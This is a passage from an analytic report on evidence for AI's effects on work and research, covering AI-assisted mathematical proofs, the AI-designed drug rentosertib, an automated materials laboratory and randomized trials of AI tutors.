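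METR's survey also asked what people would give up to keep using AI. The median respondent would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month. Someone whose work is worth 1.4 times as much with AI would lose 29% of its value without it, so the answer fits the lower end of the gains people reported. This is weak evidence, because most employees would be paid the same if they got less done and so have little reason to pay for AI that mainly benefits their employer. METR also had to use an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries, and some people offered more than they earned.

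Real choices are more convincing than hypothetical ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the developers who refused to join METR's second programming trial gave up money to avoid working without AI. These developers may have wanted AI for comfort as much as for speed. METR suggests making the salary question real by taking AI away for a month from some of the people who answer it, and asking both employers and staff what they would pay to avoid losing it.

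## Case reports from mathematics and drug development

Case reports with dates show which steps in a discovery took days and which took years, details that surveys and forecasts mostly lack. Mathematics and drug development are near opposite extremes in how much physical testing they require, since a proof needs no laboratory and a drug has to go through years of trials in people.

### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

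The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the prime numbers, and if he was right, the primes would be about as evenly spread as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with an internal version of Claude.

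Alpöge chose the approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge's note, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives the length as √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over the numbers up to a million needs about a thousand transformations. Alpöge credits Claude with tens of steps like this one and admits he is not yet an expert in parts of the argument. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey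 on a very fast horse.

The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but it built on earlier results. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced related work, including a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

Claude had also failed in an earlier attempt, a 54-hour session that Anthropic ran in August. One person talked to a coordinating copy of Claude, which gave written tasks to other copies. The tasks usually came with a test case where mathematicians know the hypothesis is false, so any argument that also "proved" that case had to be wrong. The session produced a new result about prime numbers, but Scientific American judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. By November, Alpöge was guiding the work, OpenAI's result was available, and the model may have been better. The two attempts don't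 show which of these changes mattered most.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Experts usually need months or years to check a major proof. Alpöge published this one as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person who read one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, which matters because a computer can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself. One took about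 three minutes and another took 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Most of the time saved came from having AI write the Lean code. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for a computer check of a difficult theorem, and people had to translate the proof into Lean themselves. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported their success the following July. In September 2026, OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, and only 17 more to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

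Understanding the Riemann proof will take longer. The mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) that no human fully understands it yet. Mathematicians can still use the result, because many theorems assume a generalised version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers an important part of that version, so theorems that need only this part now hold outright. Applying the proof's ideas to other problems is harder, though a shorter version posted on 25 November should help. It has 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who repeated the checks, also confirmed it.

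The proof came much earlier than forecast, but the forecasts already allowed for help from AI. The gap therefore reflects how much AI's progress surprised people, not how long mathematicians would have taken without it. Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus still pointed to 2035 just before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

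A human proof may have been close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former doctoral adviser called it credible and without major gaps, although Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If the draft holds up, AI may have brought the proof forward by only a year or two, even though Alpöge and Claude needed about a hundredth of the time Masullo spent.

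### VP ≠ VNP

A question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s was answered three days after the Riemann proof. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine every product formed by taking one entry from each row and column, and a 20-by-20 table has more than two billion billion of these products. The determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which makes a shortcut possible. The permanent adds them all, and the answer, VP ≠ VNP, implies that it has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

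The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP on 23 November, both with Lean versions. The result doesn't settle P ≠ NP itself, the most famous open problem in the field. Because two companies succeeded on the same day, the result probably didn't depend on one unusually gifted person guiding the AI, as the Riemann proof may have done.

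### Four thousand problems

OpenAI's 6 October release gives a rough idea of how often AI succeeds and fails. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the 722 manuscripts it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to OpenAI's account in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

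The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each with a solution or some progress, which suggests a success rate of 9.3%. This estimate is uncertain, partly because families may not match problems one to one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can combine a main result with its consequences and alternative proofs. Counting partial progress also raises the rate, while leaving out solutions that OpenAI thought too minor lowers it. Some mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the problems itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If so, the list may have favoured questions that suited the model.

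Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, because a sign error in one had also undermined the other two, and revised 14 more. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts. More errors may remain, since only about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. But even if a tenth of the others were wrong, the success rate would fall only to about 8.8%.

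The choice of problems matters much more. If the model had succeeded on 12% of 3,000 easier problems and 1.2% of 1,000 hard ones, the total would also be 372. The release included some very hard problems, such as one about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s, but none of the five Millennium Prize problems then outstanding. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those five, was proved six weeks later, so a problem missing from the October list was not necessarily beyond AI's reach.

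How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty, because few people may have worked on it. Some problems listed as open already have published solutions. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Lean can't catch this kind of mistake, because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

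The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used the same amount, each family of results took the equivalent of about 32 hours, including failures, which is still very little for research mathematics. But at a week per manuscript, one expert would need almost 14 years to read all 722, and much of that reading might not be worthwhile. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his speciality and found seven that seemed relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

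### A drug for scarred lungs

The slow part of drug development comes after a drug has been designed. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a protein called TNIK as a target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate drug.

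The Phase 2 trial, the first to look for signs that the drug works in patients, was encouraging but small. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug slows the disease over several years.

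On 9 September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, the large trial meant to establish whether the drug works. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The table compares rentosertib's timeline, taken from company announcements, with the typical durations in *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010), a widely used model of drug development.

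| Stage | Usual time | Rentosertib | Dates for rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate drug | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 2019 to February 2021 |
| Tests before human trials | 1 year | 1 year | to February 2022 |
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | to June 2023 |
| Phase 2 and preparing for Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | to September 2026 |
| Phase 3 and approval | 4 years | 3 to 4 years | expected 2029 to 2030 |
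| Total | 13.5 years | 10 to 11 years | |

AI seems to have saved about three years in developing the drug rentosertib, or 22% of the usual total development time. Finding the candidate went three times as fast as usual, but the whole process will be only about 1.3 times as fast, even if Phase 3 succeeds. Getting from candidate to approval will take 8.5 to 9.5 years, compared with the usual nine, so there is no sign of a speedup after the design stage.

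The three-year figure is rough. The usual 4.5 years start once researchers have a target, whereas Insilico's 18 months include the search for one, so the saving could be larger. But some conventional projects also beat the average, and researchers had already studied TNIK in cancer and made molecules that block it, so Insilico started with more knowledge than a team working on an unfamiliar protein would have.

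### Seventeen days in an automated laboratory

Unlike a proof, a new material has to be physically made, but a first test takes days rather than the years a drug needs. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. AI proposed recipes based on published papers, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. When a recipe failed, the system tried another. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, published in November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

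Chemists soon disputed the result. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. It argued that the software had misidentified most of the products, often mistaking a known compound with a disordered arrangement of atoms for a new, ordered one. The robots had worked fast, but the laboratory had no equivalent of Lean to confirm what they had made. More robots would not fix that problem, but better measurements or expert checks might, with some loss of speed.

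### From one success to a typical gain

It was clear by November 2026 that AI could supply hard steps in a major proof. Rentosertib, a drug that AI designed for a target AI chose, has reached Phase 3. These cases show what is possible, but they are famous because they went well, so they probably overstate the usual gain.

DSP-1181, an earlier AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, entered human trials in January 2020 after less than a year of exploratory research, compared with the four and a half years the companies said was usual. They dropped it after Phase 1, so even this large speedup in early research brought no treatment to patients. An average of the results for rentosertib and DSP-1181 would still be of little use, because a fair average has to include every project that started, even those that companies abandoned before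 announcing them. The materials study that MIT disowned had seemed to provide such an average.

The people and tools in these cases are unusual too. Alpöge is an expert in number theory and had a model that the public could not use. Companies also choose projects that suit AI, and may give more money and staff to a project that will bring good publicity. These cases can overstate the typical gain now and still be a fair guide to what will be common in a few years, because other researchers may get similar results as models spread and improve. In December 2025, ten months before OpenAI's release, Tao said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within the next few years.

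### Shortening the slow stages

Rentosertib's design stage was already down to 18 months, so instant design would save only another year and a half. Better candidates could save more time, because most drugs fail. In the model by Paul and colleagues, 54% of drugs pass Phase 1 and 34% of those pass Phase 2. At those rates, a team that tested one candidate at a time, with trials of the usual length, would need about 16 years on average to get one through both phases. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would halve that to about eight years without shortening any trial. In practice, several companies test drugs for the same disease at once, so patients would gain less than eight years.

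There is some evidence that AI-designed drugs fail less often in Phase 1 trials, but not in Phase 2. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% had passed Phase 1, well above the historical average. About 40% had passed Phase 2, which is close to the average, but that figure is based on only around ten drugs. AI may be better at designing safe molecules than at choosing targets that matter for the disease. A wrong target usually shows up in Phase 2, when the drug fails to help patients.

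Simulation could replace some of the tests before human trials, but that stage usually takes only a year. During trials, software could predict how patients would have fared on a placebo, so that fewer need to receive one and the trial can recruit faster. Researchers would still have to wait to see what the drug does. Trials in pulmonary fibrosis often follow patients for a year, and shortening this would require an early sign that reliably predicts later benefit and that regulators accept.

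Changes to the rules and to planning could also save time. After Insilico announced the first Phase 2 results in November 2024, it took 22 months for the first patient to enter Phase 3, longer than the whole design stage. Raising money, planning the trial and agreeing it with regulators can all take time during this gap. If the gap had been six months, patients could have had the drug 16 months sooner, almost half the time AI saved. Companies could remove the gap by starting Phase 3 before the Phase 2 results are in, but two thirds of drugs fail Phase 2, so most of those early starts would expose patients to a drug that doesn't work.

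## Trials of AI tutors

Chandar's week with the Stanford syllabus was also a case report, but claims about learning are much easier to test than claims about proofs or drugs, because everyone in a randomized trial can take the same exam after only a few weeks. In the best results so far, students learned about twice as much with an AI tutor as in class, while in the worst, students with access to one got lower grades.

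### Bloom's two sigmas

Much of the optimism about AI tutors goes back to *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), in which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average student with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above the average student in an ordinary class, or higher than 98% of that class. The problem was that no country could afford a tutor for every child, and software that tutored as well as a person would solve it.

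The figure comes from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, who taught children probability or map-making for about three weeks. Paul von Hippel, who studies education policy, reviewed them in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024) and concluded that tutoring produced only part of the gain, because the tutored children also took regular quizzes, with feedback and extra time to correct their mistakes. Classes that had the quizzes and corrections but no tutors scored about one SD above ordinary classes, which leaves about one SD for the tutoring itself. Even that may overstate the effect of tutoring, because the tutored children had to score 90% on a quiz before moving on while the classes with quizzes needed only 80%, as the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn noted in 2011.

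The tests also covered exactly what the children had just studied, and teaching tends to look more effective when the test is narrow. In a 2016 review of tutoring software that predates language models, James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher found an average gain of 0.73 SD on tests written for the evaluations but 0.13 SD on standardised tests.

Later estimates of the effect of human tutors are much lower than Bloom's. VanLehn's review found an effect of 0.79 SD. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan found an average effect of roughly 0.3 SD when they combined randomized trials of whole tutoring programmes. That is still among the largest effects of anything schools do, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year. An AI tutor that matched 0.3 SD would be very valuable.

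VanLehn's review, published more than ten years before ChatGPT, also found that software which guides students through each step of a problem raised scores by 0.76 SD, almost as much as human tutors did. But mathematics software has generally raised scores by only 0.05 to 0.20 SD in ordinary schools, which is a reason for caution about the results of AI tutor trials.

### Trials with large gains

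The most widely reported success comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 students take one lesson in class, where they worked in groups with an instructor, and another with an AI tutor. Half started with the class and half with the tutor. The teachers had written detailed instructions for the tutor to follow in each lesson, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

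The median score was 4.5 points after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*. Relative to what they already knew, students gained more than twice as much from the AI lesson. It also took less time, a median of 49 minutes compared with about 60 in class. Students therefore learned at least 2.4 times as much per minute with the AI tutor.

This result is impressive because the teachers had refined the comparison class over many years. But the trial covered only two lessons, with a test straight after each. Judging by the figures, the class also raised the median score by less than one point, so a one-point difference was enough to double the gain.

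A broader university trial used longer-term measures of learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools instructors had designed for their own courses raised exam scores by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most exams were supervised and on paper, so students could not use AI in them. The researchers measured how each class's results had changed from earlier years, then compared that change with the change in classes without the tools.

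*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, World Bank, 2025) describes a trial of a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria. Secondary school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while a teacher guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students outside the programme. The gain was 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Students outside the programme had no extra English lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of additional teaching.

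Google and Fab AI avoided this problem in Sierra Leone by replacing ordinary lessons instead of adding new ones. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Half of the classes, chosen at random within each school and year group, were assigned to use the AI model Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed it together. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions, and only 2% of its messages gave a solution directly.

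Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher at the end, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. An independent company wrote and ran the tests, and teachers of both groups had the same training. But the interval is so wide that only an estimate above about 0.23 SD would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.15 SD, any significant result would have overstated it by at least half.

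The benefit was also much larger for stronger and older students. Students who began one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who began one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The older year group gained 0.35 SD, but in the younger one, students with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Prior knowledge may partly explain this age difference, since older students probably knew more mathematics to begin with.

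Other trials have compared AI with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools, in which a Google model wrote messages to students and expert tutors checked each one before sending it. Students solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic after these chats, compared with 60.7% after chatting with a human tutor alone, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). The tutors approved about three quarters of the messages with few or no changes.

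*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors working without human supervision produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors on the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, meaning that any difference was smaller than a limit the researchers had set. The researchers also tested several AI tutors individually without correcting for the number of tests, so the overall comparison is more reliable than the result for any single tutor.

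### Trials with small gains or losses

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools, covering 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen year groups, these students practised on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and could ask for help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers.

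Being in one of these year groups raised scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. Some students left the remedial sessions as they improved, and the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year was 0.14 SD. Khan emphasises this last figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is reasonable to ask about the effect of a whole year, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the programme did nothing for students once they had left.

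None of these gains needs an AI tutor to explain it. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI found about 0.005 SD of improvement per hour of practice on average, and 0.009 in the classes that used it best. The Tennessee estimate is 0.007. Oreopoulos and Low also had records of every message that a sample of students sent to Khanmigo in the second year:

- 96% of the students sent it at least one message
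- the median student used it on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake
- 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, and 13% were things like "idk" or requests for the answer
- 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning

The trial provides little evidence of how well students learn from talking with an AI tutor, because they had so few real conversations with it. But it is good evidence of what happens when a school makes such a tutor available to struggling students.

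The worst result comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would have an AI study assistant on their course websites in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on materials that the instructors had selected. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations (4.12 points out of 100) lower than students without it. Playtech reports that the difference across all 2,379 students was 2.88 points and not statistically significant.

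Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If it had harmed only those students, they would have had to lose about 28 points on average to lower the whole group's average by 4.12. That is hard to believe, particularly since about 40% of them used it only once.

The assistant may have affected students who never opened it. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that students with access spent less time on course materials and may have gone to fewer office hours. The university's provost suggests that providing an official assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and led students to use other chatbots. Chance is also a possible cause, because with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could make a noticeable difference, even when sections of the same course are compared.

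A smaller experiment, reported in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, found no effect on grades in either direction. An instructor allowed AI in one section of a course and banned it in another for a semester. The section with AI did no better in supervised exams or final grades, though its students felt more confident and efficient. With only two sections, differences between the two groups of students could have hidden a real effect.

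### Why the results differ

The trials differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate one cause, but the table suggests several.

| Trial | Length | How students used AI | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | two lessons | lessons built around the tutor | group work in class | gain more than doubled |
| Nigeria | six weeks | after school, with a teacher | no extra lessons | +0.23 SD in English |
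| Sierra Leone | eight weeks | half of mathematics lessons, in pairs | ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | two school years | optional help during set practice | usual remedial sessions | +0.06 SD a year |
| Maryland | one semester | optional assistant | same courses without it | −0.37 SD |

In the three trials with clear gains, talking to the AI was part of the lesson. In Tennessee and Maryland, students could ignore the AI, and most did so most of the time. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini. Each school also had a staff member who charged the tablets and dealt with technical problems, and most schools would have to pay for someone to do this.

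Longer practice explains only part of the difference. Students in Tennessee practised for about 11 hours in the second year. Students in Sierra Leone practised 1.4 times as long but gained three times as much. They seem to have gained about twice as much per hour, although both estimates are imprecise and the tests were different.

Differences in what the comparison groups did can explain some of that. Most of the Tennessee schools already used other practice software in at least some remedial sessions, so the trial measured what Khan Academy and Khanmigo added to fairly good alternatives. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, scores in the ordinary classes barely changed during the trial, and lessons that teach students little are much easier to improve on. But this can't explain everything, because the Harvard tutor beat a very good class.

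It is less clear that the tutor's design matters. About 74% of requests to the Maryland assistant were for direct answers, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. A tutor that withholds answers would prevent some of this, but Khanmigo does that and still had little effect. A tutor's design can make a difference only if students want its help.

Chatbots can also start the conversation. In *Let's Chat* (2026), a chatbot without generative AI sent messages to students in large university courses, and their final grades rose. It was much simpler than the Maryland assistant, but students did not have to message it first. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically in January 2026, however, Oreopoulos and Low saw no change in how often students sent messages.

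Having adults in the room seems to do more to get students to use software than to help them learn from it. In one Stanford study, students were supposed to do two half-hour sessions with an AI tutor but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that in-person tutors got young children to use an AI reading programme more, but Oreopoulos and Low note that the children's reading did not improve as a result.

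Stronger supervision can raise achievement too. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy, and found large gains from helping the schools organise and supervise its use. If better organisation can raise achievement with ordinary software, some of the gain in Sierra Leone may have come from the planned lessons and class discussions rather than Gemini. Testing this would require a third group with the same lesson plans but no AI.

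### Averages across trials

Meta-analyses report much larger gains than most of these trials. In *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?* (2025), Deng and colleagues combined 69 experiments and estimated that ChatGPT raised academic performance by 0.71 SD. This is more than twice the average for human tutoring programmes.

That figure is probably far too high as an estimate of learning. Many of the experiments were small and short, and Deng and colleagues question how some of them tested students afterwards. If students can use ChatGPT on the work that researchers mark, a better score may only mean that ChatGPT did the work well. Some researchers therefore take the AI away before testing, to measure what students learned rather than how well they perform with AI. Maier and colleagues looked separately at whether students learned to program better and found no significant effect.

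It would be hard to get a useful average even from a meta-analysis limited to good trials. The effects in Sierra Leone, Tennessee, Maryland and the 19 universities average 0.07 SD, which is close to the Tennessee result but far from the other three. Giving more weight to precise trials, as most meta-analyses do, would bring the average even closer to the Tennessee result, since that trial has by far the narrowest interval. A head teacher who wants to know what an AI tutor would do in their school would learn more from the trial with the most similar setting.

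Who runs the trials also matters. Google took part in both the Sierra Leone and the British trials of its own models, while independent researchers found the small effect in Tennessee. Google's involvement doesn't make its results wrong, and the company registered its plan for Sierra Leone in advance. Developers can also publish bad results about their own tools, as Maryland did. But a company testing its own product will tend to choose conditions in which the product should work. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* fairly describes research on AI tutoring as limited and still emerging.

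### From standard deviations to years

Google says the gain in Sierra Leone is worth 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, and De Simone and colleagues say theirs is worth 1.5 to 2 years. It sounds impossible to learn more than a year's worth of mathematics from two lessons a week for eight weeks. The figure comes from a simple division:

years of learning = effect in SD / SD that students usually gain in a year

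A given improvement seems to be worth more years of learning when students normally learn less in a year. An effect of 0.26 SD is worth 1.3 years if students usually gain 0.2 SD a year, but 0.65 years if they gain 0.4 SD. Google's range implies a usual gain of about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, which Google took from research on low- and middle-income countries.

The usual gain also depends on age. In *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (2008), Hill and colleagues calculated how much American students gain each year on standardised mathematics tests. The gain was 1.14 SD in the first year after kindergarten but only 0.14 SD between the ages of about 16 and 17. An effect of 0.26 SD would equal less than three months of usual progress for the younger children and almost two years for the older ones.

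The estimate of extra learning time is also uncertain because the effect itself is uncertain. If a year of learning equals 0.2 SD, the interval for Sierra Leone runs from about seven weeks of extra learning to almost two and a half years.

The comparison group's gain comes from the same schools and the same test, but dividing by it can give almost any answer when it is close to zero. In Sierra Leone, the ordinary classes improved by only 0.007 SD during the trial and the Gemini classes by 0.324 SD, which would mean that students learned 46 times as fast with Gemini. That ratio is meaningless because the ordinary classes' gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

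In Sierra Leone, half of the questions were about topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered other parts of the same syllabus and basic skills from earlier years. Students with Gemini answered more of these questions correctly, but "years of learning" also doesn't mean that they covered the following year's syllabus. They would still have to study it, perhaps from a better starting point.

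### Learning more and learning sooner

Nearly all of these trials fixed the study time, or at least the length of the course, and measured how much students learned. Calculating how much sooner students with an AI tutor would reach a given level also requires knowing their normal rate of progress.

Suppose students in Tennessee usually gain 0.3 SD in a 36-week school year, which is about what Hill and colleagues found for that age group. An extra 0.06 SD would mean they learn 1.2 times as fast, so at a steady rate they would reach their usual end-of-year level after 30 weeks. The extra 0.14 SD for students who took part all year would mean they learn about 1.5 times as fast and reach that level after 25 weeks. Real students may not learn at a steady rate, and those in remedial sessions may usually gain less than 0.3 SD.

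Kestin and colleagues recorded how long students took, so their trial provides the best evidence that AI can save time. But students stopped at the end of a lesson, not when they reached a set level. A student who took 49 minutes and learned more than the class might have matched it after 25 minutes, or only after 45 if most of the understanding came at the end.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students the same 25 minutes to prepare for an economics exam and paid them for good results. Students with an AI tutor and the textbook scored 0.23 SD higher than those with the textbook alone, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. This is clean evidence that students learned more in the same time, though only over 25 minutes.

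In another large trial, students with AI moved through the material more slowly. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) covers more than 6,000 middle-school students from the same Tennessee district, who practised mathematics with or without AI help. Some had to master one level before going on to the next. Students with AI attempted fewer questions but answered more of them correctly, and they did only marginally better in a test a week later. They may have been slower because they were thinking harder about their mistakes, but there was little sign that AI got them to the same level sooner.

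In the semester-long experiment with two sections, students who used AI may have earned the same grades with less work. If so, they learned faster without learning more, and an ordinary trial would show no effect. The students said they worked more efficiently, but nobody seems to have checked this against a record of their hours, and people's estimates of how much time AI saves them are unreliable.

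A better test would let students study until they passed a fixed exam and record how long each took. It would need to count all study time, including time at home, and keep track of students who gave up. If it left them out, AI could appear to speed up learning simply because slower students using it had dropped out.

None of these trials found anything like Chandar's experience of learning months of material in a week, which would be at least eight times the usual speed. The closest result is the 2.4 times at Harvard, for single lessons. But Chandar chose the subject and wanted to learn it, whereas the students in Tennessee were children in compulsory remedial sessions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. The average effect in a school may therefore be a poor guide to the effect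 on the most motivated learners. No trial has yet compared how people like Chandar do over a whole course with and without AI.

The benefit also depends on whether the faster rate lasts. A student who learns 1.2 times as fast for ten school years ends up two years ahead, while one who gains 0.06 SD in the first year and then returns to the old rate stays at most about seven weeks ahead. Most of the trials lasted less than a semester, so they cannot show whether students would keep learning faster.

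The Tennessee trial is the only one here that ran for more than a year, and it gives no sign of a lasting increase in speed. Students who joined the programme in its second year gained 0.22 SD that year, while students who had already spent a year in it gained 0.09. The returning students may have grown tired of the software, or they may have been slower learners, since the ones who stayed were those who still needed remedial lessons. Oreopoulos and Low also looked for the first year's gain after the summer holiday and found no trace of it, but that gain was so small that they could not have detected it even if all of it had lasted.

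## Tests of what people can do without the AI afterwards

A student who solves ten equations with a chatbot may have learned how to solve equations or may have copied the answers, and the finished work looks the same either way. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, which is how well someone does during practice, from *learning*, which is a lasting change in what the person can do. A hard exercise can lower performance but improve learning, so that a student makes many mistakes now and does better a month later.

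This is why some researchers take the AI away before testing people. Records of AI use can't replace these tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records cover vast numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people gain new skills, but only in much smaller groups.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

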